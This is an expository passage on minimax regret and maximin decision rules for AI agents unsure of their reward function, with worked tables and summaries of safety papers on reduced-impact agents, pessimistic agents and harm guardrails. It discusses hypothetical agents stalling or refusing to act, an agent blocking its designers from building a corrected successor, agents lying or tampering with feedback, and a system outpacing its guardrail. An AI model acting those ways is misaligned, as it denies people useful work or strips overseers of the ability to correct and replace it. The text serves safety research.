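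Minimax regret and maximin differ on two properties. Column linearity requires that adding a constant to one candidate's column leave the ranking unchanged, and of the two rules only minimax regret satisfies it. Row adjunction, now usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that a new option leave the ranking of the old ones unchanged. Minimax regret violates this requirement, but maximin satisfies it because an option's lowest value doesn't depend on what else is available.

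Averaging the columns with equal weights would satisfy both, but the choice would then depend on how often each candidate appears in the list. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are listed once each, B has the higher total, 11 to 10, but if $r_1$ is listed twice, A does, 18 to 16. An agent that doesn't know how to assign probabilities may not know how finely to divide its candidates either.

Puppe and Schlag think column linearity has little intuitive appeal, and they replace it with a condition called independence. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent's choice takes effect or something happens that the choice can't influence. Independence requires the agent to rank its options as it would without the coin. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the only candidates, both rules select B. Now suppose a power cut stops the agent half the time, and the result is worth 0 under $r_1$ and 10 under $r_2$ whatever the agent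 chose. On average, A is then worth 4 and 6, and B is worth 2.5 and 8. Maximin now selects A, because A's worst value is 4 and B's is 2.5. Minimax regret still selects B, because every regret is halved. Stoye (2011) found that independence is the axiom that separates minimax regret from maximin.

The axioms behind maximin don't always support its treatment of $r_3$. Suppose that $r_1$ and $r_2$ can assign only values from 0 to 10, while every value that $r_3$ can assign is below −50. Puppe and Schlag show that in such a case, a rule that ignores $r_3$ and applies maximin to $r_1$ and $r_2$ also satisfies all of Milnor's axioms for maximin. In the original table, this rule picks B, whose worst value under $r_1$ and $r_2$ is 5. The axioms single out maximin only if the ranges of possible values overlap. A designer who uses the other rule needs some reason beyond preferences alone to believe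 that $r_3$'s values lie below the others.

The failure of row adjunction has a cost that the original table can show. Add an option C, worth 16 under $r_1$, 0 under $r_2$ and −120 under $r_3$. The regrets become:

| Option | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| N (null) | 16 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 20 | 20 |

The agent doesn't choose C, which has the largest regret. But adding C raises the best value under $r_1$ from 8 to 16, which adds 8 to every other option's regret under $r_1$. B's largest regret goes from 3 to 11 and A's from 4 to 8, so the choice moves from B to A, even though neither option has changed. Under maximin, A, B and N stay tied at −100 and C comes last.

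Randomizing doesn't prevent the reversal. Without C, the best lottery gives B a probability of 4/7. With C available, it gives A a probability of 5/7, C a probability of 2/7, and B a probability of zero.

The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954. Savage illustrated it with a shopper who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore buys a duck instead of a chicken. Savage agreed that this would be absurd if anyone claimed that minimax regret selects the best option, but he replied that nobody does, because it is only a rule of thumb for when people can't say which option is best. He also thought the reversal could be reasonable for a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might settle on duck as a compromise once some members learn that goose is available.

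He drew the same conclusion from the problem of estimating a coin's probability of heads when the penalty is the squared error. After 100,000 tosses, the obvious estimate is the share of heads. The minimax regret estimate is slightly closer to ½. It lowers the largest expected penalty by about 0.6%, but does worse whenever the true probability differs from ½ by more than about 0.04. Most people would accept a slightly higher maximum in exchange for a lower expected penalty at almost all other probabilities.

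Savage's further reply to Chernoff also applies to maximin. According to his sure-thing principle, a result that two options share shouldn't affect the choice between them. He argued that a rule that ranks options consistently and respects this principle practically amounts to assigning probabilities. Someone who won't assign probabilities therefore has to give up either consistent ranking or the sure-thing principle. Maximin ranks options consistently but violates the principle. In the original table, the result that A and B share under $r_3$ makes them tie.

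Puppe and Schlag show that minimax regret satisfies a weaker version of row adjunction, under which a new option can affect the ranking of the old ones only if it is better than all of them in at least one state (here, under at least one candidate reward function). If C were worth 8 or less under $r_1$, the agent would still pick B. Reversals come from drastic options that are excellent under one candidate and terrible under another, and an agent with many ways to act may have many of those. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) treats the reversals as the observable sign that a person perceives ambiguity.

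### Asking questions until the regret is gone

Minimax regret also gives an agent a way to decide what it needs to know. Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random decision problems with 10 states and 5 actions each, so every problem had 50 unknown rewards. The agent began with a lower and an upper bound on each reward and could ask whether a reward was at least as high as the midpoint of its interval. Either answer halved the interval.

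They paired each decision rule with two ways of choosing questions. In the simpler one, the agent asks about the reward with the widest interval. The other weights each interval by how often the agent would collect that reward under its current policy. For minimax regret, it also uses how often the agent would collect the reward under the rival policy against which its regret is largest. The agent therefore doesn't ask about a reward in a place that neither policy visits, even if the interval is wide.

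With minimax regret and weighted questions, the largest regret fell to zero in under 100 questions on average, fewer than two per reward. At that point, the agent's policy was optimal under every reward function still in the set. The agent had not identified the correct one, because the intervals still added up to 67.8% of their original length. It had asked no questions about most of the rewards and up to eight about a few. When the agent used the same rule but asked about the widest interval, the intervals shrank to 15.6% of their original length, but regret fell more slowly.

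The second test was a small computing task in which the agent divided three units of resource between two servers as demand changed. It had 90 states and 10 actions, giving 900 rewards. Both rules used weighted questions. The questions covered about 12% of the rewards under minimax regret and about 68% under maximin. Under minimax regret, the regret was close to zero after 200 questions.

The decision rule may account for only part of this. The slower fall with widest-interval questions shows that the choice of questions makes a large difference even when the rule stays the same. Another result from the random problems also suggests this. Except at the very start, the regret procedure with weighted questions achieved higher worst-case values than the maximin procedures. This would have been impossible if they had all had the same information, because a maximin policy has the highest worst-case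 value by definition. Regan and Boutilier attribute the result to more informative questions.

The rule still matters indirectly, since the weighted method builds its questions around the policy that the rule selects. It probably matters directly too, since Regan and Boutilier report that regret policies far outperformed maximin policies when scored against the true reward function. But the figures of under 100 questions, and of 12% against 68%, describe whole procedures, so they don't show that minimax regret makes better decisions than maximin from the same evidence.

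Minimax regret can take more computation than maximin. An agent can find a maximin policy with a pair of linear programs, a kind of optimization that computers solve quickly. If the candidate set is a short list and the agent may randomize, minimax regret is also a linear program, with one constraint for each candidate. But 50 independent intervals form a box with $2^{50}$ corners, about a million billion, and any corner might be the reward function with the largest regret. Regan and Boutilier found their exact method practical only for small problems, though a faster approximation had an average error well under 10%.

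Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, studied lists of models that may differ in both their rewards and how the environment responds. They proved that finding a minimax regret policy without randomization is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. They also studied the case where an operator prepares several policies in advance and chooses among them after learning, just before deployment, which model is correct. On every benchmark, adding a second policy reduced regret more than any later addition, often to nearly zero. Most of the regret in those problems came from using a single policy for models that require different behavior.

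### Training agents to minimize regret

In some problems, minimax regret guarantees success wherever success is possible. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proved this for an agent that is uncertain about its environment. In that setting, each column of the table stands for a possible environment.

Their theorem assumes that every achievable reward counts as either a success or a failure, that the lowest success exceeds the highest failure by a gap $C$, and that rewards within each class differ by less than $C$. It also assumes that some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible. Under these assumptions, every minimax regret policy does the same.

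In every environment, a policy that succeeds wherever possible ends up in the same class as the best policy there, so its regret is always less than the gap $C$. A policy that fails where another would have succeeded has a regret of at least $C$ in that environment, so it can't minimize maximum regret.

Maximin offers no such guarantee, as a counterexample in the same appendix shows. One policy earns 0 in each of two environments. The other earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. A reward from 75 to 100 is a success, and one from −1 to 0 is a failure. Maximin selects the policy that earns 0 and never succeeds, to avoid a loss of 1. This repeats the choice of N over A and B under $r_4$, with a larger gain at stake. The maximum regret is 100 for the first policy and 1 for the second, so minimax regret selects the second.

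Maximizing expected value can also fail. In another example with five environments, a safe policy earns 75 in every environment, and five risky policies each earn 0 in a different environment and 100 in the other four. Whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the environments, at least one risky policy has an expected reward of 80 or more, so the agent picks a policy that could earn 0. The largest regret is 25 for the safe policy and 100 for each risky policy.

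However, the guarantee only covers an agent that chooses a policy without randomizing. If the agent could draw one of the five risky policies at random, its expected reward would be 80 in every environment and its expected regret would be 20. This is lower than the safe policy's 25, but the agent would fail one time in five. The theorem also doesn't cover candidates that conflict so much that no single policy can succeed under all of them, as with $v$ and $-v$.

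Dennis and colleagues used regret to train agents to navigate mazes. In an older method, an adversary designs the mazes and gets more reward the worse the agent does. The adversary can then do best by walling off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from a maze that no policy can solve. Such a maze plays the same role as $r_3$. The new method adds a second agent that attempts each maze, and the adversary's reward is the second agent's score minus the first's. An unsolvable maze gives the adversary no reward, so it has to look for mazes that the second agent can solve and the first can't yet. Agents trained this way solved an unfamiliar labyrinth and maze that defeated agents trained with the older method or on random layouts.

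*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* applies the idea to agents that learn the wrong goal. In one of its environments, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner during training. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner does almost as well in training as one that has learned to go to the cheese, because the two behave differently only in the rare layouts where the cheese is elsewhere.

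The paper proves that if such layouts are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the corner can come within any given tolerance of the highest expected value. By contrast, a policy within that tolerance of the minimax regret is also within that tolerance of the best possible value, no matter how often each layout appears. If the mouse ignored the cheese, an adversary could cause high regret by choosing only the layouts that reveal the mistake.

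This strong result depends on the mouse seeing the maze's layout, so that a single policy can be optimal in every maze and the minimax regret is zero. An agent that can't tell which candidate reward function is correct usually has no such policy. The paper extends its bound to agents that see only part of their situation, but the extended bound has to allow for the regret that no fixed policy can avoid.

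The experiments used three kinds of maze and varied the share of revealing layouts from 0.001% to 10%. In two kinds of maze, mice trained in the ordinary way on random layouts pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the layouts were revealing. In the third, they did so until about 1% were. In the cheese-in-the-corner mazes, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. The strongest method modified existing layouts and received the exact best score for each from a separate program. It produced the right behavior in all three kinds of maze at every nonzero share tested.

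Without that program, the training method has to estimate the best possible score, and can do worse than ordinary training. This happened in the third environment, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. The revealing layouts had many keys and few chests, so the mouse rarely achieved a high score by chance. The method took the highest score so far as the best possible one, so it underestimated the regret in those layouts. This error affected the adversary that could modify layouts more than a simpler one that could only replay them.

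An appendix also shows that training for the highest worst-case value can produce the wrong goal when some layouts offer little reward to any policy. Minimizing regret avoids that problem, but the study assumes that the training reward correctly favors the true goal in the rare layouts. An agent with several candidate reward functions has no such reward to rely on, because the candidates may disagree in those layouts. The paper leaves to future work how to train agents whose true goal remains uncertain there.

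## The case for inaction as a safe default

Minimax regret accepts some harm under $r_4$ in exchange for gains under $r_1$ and $r_2$. Defenders of inaction reject that trade because, if $r_4$ is correct, the agent has done real harm for gains that don't exist. They think an agent that can't find an action acceptable under every candidate reward function should do nothing, leaving the world as it would have been without the agent.

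### Taylor's reduced-impact design

The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor turned this idea into a design for a reduced-impact AI, a system meant to be useful without serious side effects. The designers begin with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of utility functions, each of which gives a number to every possible outcome. These are the candidate reward functions, and the designers should be confident that the correct one is among them. They also give the agent a body of observations $O$ that tells it which world it is in. Next, they shift each candidate so that its expected value is zero if the agent shuts down at once:

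$$\mathbb{E}[v(X)\mid O,\text{shutdown}]=0\quad\text{for every } v\in\mathcal{V}$$

Here $X$ is the outcome. The agent then chooses its policy by maximin:

$$\max_\pi\min_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}[v(X)\mid O,\pi]$$

Worst-case choice guarantees that the agent's policy does at least as well in expectation as shutting down under every candidate reward function in the set, whatever the scale of each. Shutting down is always available and scores 0, so the agent never picks a policy with a lower worst-case score.

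Conditioning on the observations $O$ keeps the agent from trading one world off against another. Suppose a policy gains 10 under $v_1$ and loses 5 under $v_2$ in our world, but loses 5 under $v_1$ and gains 10 under $v_2$ in another world that seemed equally likely beforehand. The policy gains an average of 2.5 under each candidate, so an agent that ignored its observations would accept it, and people in our world would bear the loss if $v_2$ were correct. An agent that uses $O$ scores the policy only in our world and rejects it.

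Taylor concedes that the agent may be unable to do anything except shut down, for example if the set contains both $v$ and $-v$. A defender can reply that shutting down is the right response to such a set. Designers who include both functions haven't told the agent whether $v$ measures something good or something bad, so any action that changes $v$ is a guess.

### Adding a task

To get some work out of the system, Taylor considers a variant with a task objective $u$ and a small weight $\varepsilon$:

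$$\max_\pi\Big(\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[u(X)\mid O,\pi,u]+\min_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}[v(X)\mid O,\pi,v]\Big)$$

The extra $u$ or $v$ after the bar means that the agent predicts what will happen if that function is correct. People may behave differently in each case, and their behavior affects the outcome.

A weaker guarantee remains. If $u$ runs from 0 to 1, immediate shutdown scores at least 0. The task can add at most $\varepsilon$ to any other policy's score, so the chosen policy can't lose more than $\varepsilon$ under any candidate. But the protection now depends on each candidate's scale. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, there is almost no protection under a candidate that scores its worst disaster at −0.01, but a great deal if that candidate is multiplied by a thousand.

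Taylor hoped that this variant would also respond to a shutdown button. Suppose the user presses the button with probability 1% if $u$ is correct and 90% if $v$, the only other candidate, is correct. Pursuing the task gains 1 under $u$ and loses 0.05 under $v$, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Continuing after a press would add 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.001 to the first term and take 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 from the second, so the agent gives up the task. If nobody presses the button, pursuing the task adds 0.099 to the first term and takes 0.005 from the second, so the agent continues.

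An agent that gives up its task may still keep acting. By the time the user presses the button, the agent may already have lowered the value of some candidate reward function, and its score still depends on the lowest value. Its best next move may be to repair the damage by raising that value. A household robot might replace a mug it broke, but a powerful system could attempt something much larger, and Taylor warns that this could be quite dangerous. The limit on expected losses still applies, but only if the agent calculates correctly, and the designers may have pressed the button because they doubted that it does.

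A button press must also give the agent new information, so the agent must already treat a press as evidence against $u$, and $O$ must not contain so much information that a press adds nothing. This limit on $O$ conflicts with the need to tell the agent as much as possible about the world.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee covers every candidate in the set and any weighted sum of them with no negative weights. If the correct reward function is such a sum, shutdown is still worth 0 and the chosen plan's expected reward can't be lower. A set with one candidate for clean floors and another for unbroken mugs therefore protects every mixture of the two, but not the houseplants if nobody thought of them. The rule also doesn't limit how much the agent changes. A drastic plan that gains more on every listed candidate beats a modest one, and it could do serious harm to something the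 set omits.

Designers can reduce that risk by admitting more candidates, but the agent then does less. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested a similar trade-off in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Their agent chose repeatedly among ten actions and began with 1,024 theories about the reward from each action. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion, which ended the episode. A guardrail blocked an action if any theory in a plausible set gave that action too high a chance of causing an explosion, and the episode also ended if all ten actions were blocked. With the widest sets, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward, while with the narrowest it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent.

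The proof shows how wide the set may have to be. Theories are ranked by probability, and a theory belongs to the set if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the total probability of that theory and all more probable ones. The true theory stays in the set throughout, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005. In the tests, the guardrail overestimated the risk more often than the proof guarantees, even with much larger values of $\alpha$. But with large values it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, so its good overall record came from less dangerous actions.

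Cohen and Hutter prove a guarantee that covers harms nobody has listed. Their agent's models of the world predict rewards as well as observations, so each contains a candidate reward function. Suppose there has never been a fire in the kitchen. Besides the true model, the agent considers one that is identical except that all rewards after a fire are zero forever, which is the worst possible outcome because rewards run from 0 to 1. Until there is a fire, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can favor one over the other.

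If the agent's set is wide enough to keep the second model in it, starting a fire has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else, or hands control to a mentor, a trusted human or policy, if every option has a worst-case value of zero. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

where $\beta$ is the share of the agent's total belief that its set of models has to cover, $w$ is the prior probability of the true model, and $c$ is the prior probability of the disastrous model divided by $w$. If $c$ and $w$ are each one in a thousand, a 95% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.99999995. The theorem also requires the true model to be among those the agent considers, and the event to be simple enough for the models to detect. The designers don't have to describe the event, but they do have to accept a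 very cautious agent.

Taylor's guarantee also depends on what the agent knows, because it concerns expected values given $O$. Suppose an action gains 1 if a building is empty and loses 50 if someone is inside. An agent that thinks there is a 1% chance someone is inside expects to gain 0.49, so it acts. If the designers know that someone is inside, they expect a loss of 50. Taylor therefore wants the agent to have all its designers' information, but doubts that they could write down everything they remember. She also worries that an agent with the right information but imperfect reasoning could be just as dangerous.

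The agent has to predict the value of shutdown, which serves as the zero point. Suppose shutdown is really worth 30 under some candidate, but the agent estimates 20. It may then accept a policy worth 22, which is 8 less than shutdown. If it overestimated the value of shutdown, it would reject useful policies. Errors that affect the estimates for shutdown and the policy equally cancel out, but predicting what people will do without the agent may be very different from predicting what the agent will do. Taylor's example is the probability that people build a safe AI after the shutdown. She says it isn't clear how the design would behave if the agent couldn't work out all the consequences of what it knows.

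### Objections about the candidates in the set

A commenter on Taylor's proposal asked what happens if one of the candidates is a mistake. The agent might predict that its designers will notice the mistake and build a successor without that candidate. It would then have a reason to stop them from building the successor, or to make the successor keep the mistaken candidate.

Taylor replied that the zero point already accounts for this. If the agent shuts down, people go on to design their next AI, so the benefits of that AI are part of the outcome worth 0. Blocking the next AI might gain 5 under the mistaken candidate and lose 5 under the correct one. Its worst-case score would then be −5, so the agent would reject it. Her reply holds only if the successor's values are in the first agent's set of candidates. If they aren't, no candidate counts against interference. The design is therefore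 least reliable when the designers discover that they left something out, which is also when they most need to replace the agent.

The commenter's other objection was that a candidate with much lower values than the rest would take up all of the agent's attention and resources. Taylor pointed out that setting every candidate to 0 at shutdown removes the simplest form of this problem, but she granted that one candidate might still be much harder to raise above zero than the others. Suppose the agent has 11 units of effort, and each unit adds 1 under an easy candidate or 0.1 under a hard one. A maximin agent spends 1 unit on the easy candidate and 10 on the hard one, gaining 1 under each. This is wasteful if the hard candidate is wrong, but the result is still better than shutdown under both candidates.

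Another suggestion in the discussion was to use a soft minimum, which gives most of the weight to the worst candidate and a little to the others. One version scores an action with gains $g_1,\dots,g_n$ as

$$-\frac1k\ln\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-k g_i}\right)$$

A larger $k$ brings the score closer to the ordinary minimum. In the earlier table with $r_4$, B's changes in reward are 5, 6 and −1 under $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_4$. With $k=1$ its score is about 0.1, so the agent picks B over doing nothing. With $k=10$ the score is about −0.9, so the agent does nothing. The softer rule gets the agent to act by letting gains under $r_1$ and $r_2$ offset a loss under $r_4$, which Taylor's guarantee rules out.

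### Graceful failure and irreversible harm

Michael Cohen, who developed the pessimistic agent with Hutter, defends a more practical version in *Safety cases for Pessimism*. One part of the system, the adversary, learns the world model that gives the agent the lowest rewards while still fitting the training data nearly as well as the best model does. The agent then trains inside this model, so it can try new actions there before taking any in the real world.

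Cohen uses lying as an example. Suppose every lie in the training data received the lowest possible reward. The most likely explanation might be that people punish the lies they detect, in which case an undetectable lie would earn a higher reward. But the data also fit a model in which every lie gets the lowest reward, and the adversary can choose that one. The agent therefore learns not to lie, even if lying well would be rewarded under the more likely model. Cohen applies the same reasoning to an agent that might tamper with its own feedback.

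The adversary can also use this freedom to stop the agent altogether. Cohen concedes that the agent can't act if the adversary can find a plausible account of how every action ends badly. He writes that if pessimism hampers an agent too much, this would be "a graceful failure, rather than a catastrophic ..."

The argument for inaction as a default is that designers can replace a useless agent or give it a better set of candidate reward functions, but they can't undo some harms. Suppose a robot's work is worth 1 unit per day for ten years, or about 3,650 units. If it stalls and the designers take 30 days to fix it, they lose 30 units. If it causes an accident on the first day that ends the project, they lose all 3,650, which is more than they would lose from a hundred such stalls, as well as whatever the accident destroyed.

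Cohen and Hutter note that no algorithm can guarantee low regret in every environment, because some environments contain traps, mistakes that permanently rule out good results. An agent that has to learn by trying things may fall into a trap before it has any evidence that the trap is there.

Small risks add up too. Bengio and colleagues calculate that an agent that takes a 10% risk of an explosion at each of 25 steps has about a 93% chance of causing one. In their experiment, loosening the guardrail at first increased the agent's reward. But when the guardrail allowed risks of up to 10% per action, loosening it too far reduced the reward, because so many episodes ended early. Some caution can therefore increase the agent's own reward.

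Experiments with a stricter rule were less favorable. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which agents always planned for the worst possible return, and such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Cohen's asymmetry can still hold here, but only if caution prevents enough irreversible harm to outweigh the work it blocks.

The designers must also be able to notice a stall, keep control of the system and improve it. A replacement with the same rule and the same candidates would stall again, and if this went on for ten years, the designers would lose the whole 3,650 even without an accident. They might remove candidates until the agent acts, but if they removed the correct one, they would lose the protection it provides.

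The agent must not be able to get around the check either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a separate AI as a guardrail that withholds an answer if the estimated probability of harm is too high. The proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards, since a more capable system might find ways past it.

Finally, inaction is a safe default only if its outcome is tolerable. The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an answer would raise the probability of harm compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer and can switch to a safe fallback policy. If harm has a 50% chance either way, the answer passes, because withholding it wouldn't help. Inaction is no longer the safer choice when waiting allows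 irreversible harm, as it would for a robot beside a drowning child.

### Less cautious rivals

A safe agent that does little may also lose out to a less cautious one. According to *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, the standard objection to expensive safety measures is that any lab that pays for them gets undercut by one that doesn't. This means the stalled agent in Cohen's argument might be replaced by one from a competitor with lower standards.

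*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents an economic model of firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more firms also raises the risk of catastrophe, because the industry spends a larger share on speed. In such a market, other firms may continue developing the technology after one stops. The model suggests that regulation, consolidation or binding commitments could help in some circumstances, but a firm can't bring about most of these by changing its agent's decision rule.

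A firm can, however, pay for caution on only some tasks. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* argues that the standard objection assumes caution costs the same for every action, whereas fewer than 1% of tasks may carry a catastrophic risk. If a careful agent cost 20 times as much as an ordinary one but handled only 1% of the tasks, the total cost would rise by 19%. Cohen likewise suggests that an agent could be pessimistic about whether it is telling a lie and neutral about risk elsewhere, so that a far-fetched theory, such as one in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays, wouldn't stop it from taking a ferry.

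Both proposals need a reliable way to recognize dangerous cases, since a dangerous action misclassified as safe escapes the strict test. They also help less with an agent that stalls than with one that is merely expensive, because a stalled agent leaves the risky 1% of tasks undone, and a rival may be willing to take them on.

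## The case for changing the hypotheses or the reference point

A designer who uses maximin has to supply a set of candidate reward functions and a zero point for each. When the rule leads to inaction or indifference, some researchers blame these inputs rather than the rule. They think the zero point is wrong, or the set includes candidates nobody has reason to believe. The designer can change either input and still use maximin.

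### A reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* builds the candidate set from a reward function that somebody has already written. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. It doesn't occur to her that the robot might meet lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the function literally drives through the lava.

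The robot can instead treat her reward function as evidence about what she wants. Suppose each route $\xi$ has a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as how much grass it crosses, and its reward is a weighted sum $w\cdot\phi(\xi)$. Alice wrote the weights $\tilde w$. The robot assumes she tends to write weights that produce good behavior on the maps she had in mind. It works out the average features $\tilde\phi$ that a robot following $\tilde w$ would collect on those maps, and then judges how likely it is that any other weights $w$ are the ones she really wants:

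$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior probability of $w$, and $\beta$ is the robot's estimate of how good Alice is at designing rewards. The numerator is large if the behavior she produced is good according to $w$. The term $Z(w)$ adds up the same quantity over all the weights she could have written, so rating every behavior highly does not make $w$ more probable.

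Alice's maps contain no lava, so changing the weight on lava does not change how a robot behaves on them. Every lava weight therefore fits the evidence equally well, and the robot is left with its prior. It samples weight vectors from this distribution and plans the route with the highest reward under the worst of them. Some sampled vectors give lava a very low reward, so the robot goes around it.

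### Whichever action scores zero

The robot's worst-case plan depends on where the features' zero is set, but the probabilities in this calculation don't. Adding the same amount to the features of every route on Alice's maps multiplies the numerator and $Z(w)$ by the same factor, which cancels.

Suppose the robot has sampled two weight vectors, (3, 1) and (1, 2), and can choose between an action with features (2, 1) and one with features (1, 2). The first action is worth 7 under the first weight vector and 4 under the second. The second action is worth 5 under both, so maximin picks it.

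Suppose the designer now subtracts (2, 1) from the features of both actions. The action that had those features is worth 0 under both weight vectors, and its rival is worth −2 and 1, so maximin switches to the action worth 0. If the designer subtracts (1, 2) instead, the rival is worth 0 under both and the other action is worth 2 and −1, so maximin switches back to the rival. Each time, the robot picks the action whose features the designer has set to zero, although the ranking of the two actions under each weight vector has not changed.

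Rewards therefore have to be compared with a reference point, and *Inverse Reward Design* tests three. One is the initial state, which, as mentioned earlier, keeps an unsure robot in place. Another is the average features from training, which are given a value of zero. An unsure robot then tries to reproduce the mix of terrain it would have met on Alice's maps.

The remaining option subtracts a different amount for each weight vector, the logarithm of a sum over all possible routes:

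$$c_w=\log\int\exp(w\cdot\phi(\xi))\,d\xi$$

The remaining score, $w\cdot\phi(\xi)-c_w$, is the logarithm of the probability that a slightly erratic planner with weights $w$ would take route $\xi$. The robot looks for a route that such a planner could plausibly take under every sampled set of weights, so it has no fixed behavior to fall back on. With a finite list of routes and large differences in reward, the best route dominates the sum in $c_w$, and the score is close to minus the regret, which also uses a reference point that varies by candidate.

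Each of these reference points leads to a different choice in the running example with $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_4$. Suppose the agent did A in training, and replace the integral with a sum over the three options. The table gives each option's worst score:

| Reference point | A | B | N (null) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state (doing nothing) | −1 | −1 | 0 | N |
| Training behavior (A) | 0 | −3 | −8 | A |
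| Log normalizer | −4.02 | −3.05 | −8.05 | B |

### The Lavaland experiment

*Inverse Reward Design* tests the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps have dirt and grass in the same proportions, but 5% of the ground is lava. The experiment compares two robots by the share of runs in which they touch lava. One takes the designer's reward literally, and the other infers a distribution over rewards and plans for the worst case.

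In one of the four versions, the robot has a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava, but the designer's reward gives no useful information about lava. In another, the robot has two sensors that agree throughout training, but in the test maps one reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. A robot that takes the reward literally may head for the lava if the designer happened to base the reward on the sensor that reads lava as the target. The cautious robot treats rewards based on either sensor as equally likely, so it goes to the target that both recognize.

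In the two harder versions, the robot has no label for lava. It sees 50 numbers for each patch of ground, drawn from a different distribution for each type of terrain. The designer either fits a reward directly to these numbers or trains a classifier for dirt, grass and target and defines the reward on the classifier's output.

The cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal one in both simple versions, and did about as well when the designer fitted the reward to the raw numbers. The version with the classifier was much harder for every method. A classifier that has never seen lava must still give it some label, and if it labels one patch "target", the robot has a reason to go there. Inference is also harder because the reward is no longer a simple weighted sum of what the robot sees.

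A preliminary comparison of planning methods used the two simple versions. Taking the minimum at each step made the largest difference, for the sampling reason given earlier. Among the reference points, training behavior did best. The paper attributes this to the similarity between the training and test maps, since a robot can usually find a route like those it would have taken in training. According to the paper, the right choice probably depends on the situation. If every route crossed unfamiliar ground, the robot would have no such behavior to copy.

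Touching lava is also a one-sided measure, because a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The paper notes in its discussion that the cautious robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, since nothing in the evidence distinguishes the two. Suppose a shortcut over unknown terrain saves 2 points, and the terrain is worth anywhere from −10 to 10 under the sampled weights. The robot takes the long way round, giving up a possible gain of 12 to avoid a possible loss of 8.

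Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, compared four ways of being cautious on similar maps. Two of them took the worst reward at each step from 10 or 100 sampled weight vectors. The other two took the average reward and subtracted either its variance or 100 times its variance. Subtracting the unmultiplied variance lost the least reward and made the reward most predictable. Liampas plotted routes for two of the methods, the worst of 100 samples and 100 times the variance, and both kept the agent close to its starting point while it was unsure of the true reward function. Even the best method took very safe routes with much smaller rewards until the agent was almost certain.

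Liampas warns that an agent with a large enough variance penalty might choose a harmful action because it is certain of the result. Suppose one action is worth −5 under every candidate reward function and another is worth 2 or 4 with equal probability. The second action has an average of 3 and a variance of 1, so with a penalty multiplier of 100 it scores −97, and the agent chooses the action worth −5. Maximin avoids this failure and picks the second action, because its worst value is 2.

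### Reference points in preference learning

Researchers who tune language models on human preferences have also had to choose a reference point, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures each policy's value relative to that of a fixed calibration policy, so any amount added equally to the rewards of all answers to a prompt cancels out.

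Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, used a similar device in a worst-case rule. Their reward is a weighted sum $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, where $s$ is the prompt and $a$ the answer. Comparisons give an estimate of the weights $\theta$ and a set $\Theta$ of other weights that fit nearly as well. The agent scores a policy by its lowest value over that set, after subtracting a reference vector $v$ from the features:

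$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\theta\cdot(\phi(s,\pi(s))-v)\big]$$

They explain the subtraction with two answers whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The answers differ only in the second feature, so comparing them reveals something about the second weight but nothing about the first, however many people the researchers ask. If $v$ is zero, the unknown first weight adds to the agent's uncertainty about both answers, and the theoretical limit on the agent's losses can become arbitrarily large. Setting $v$ to (1, 0) cancels that weight, and the corresponding factor in the limit is then at most 1.

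Zhu and colleagues recommend setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data. They remark that subtracting a constant vector doesn't change the policy. This is true for any single $\theta$, but not in general for the minimum over a set, as the example with (2, 1) and (1, 2) showed. An answer whose features equal $v$ scores 0, and a different answer beats it only if its estimated gain is larger than the uncertainty about that gain. The agent therefore gives the most common kind of answer when it has little evidence that another is better.

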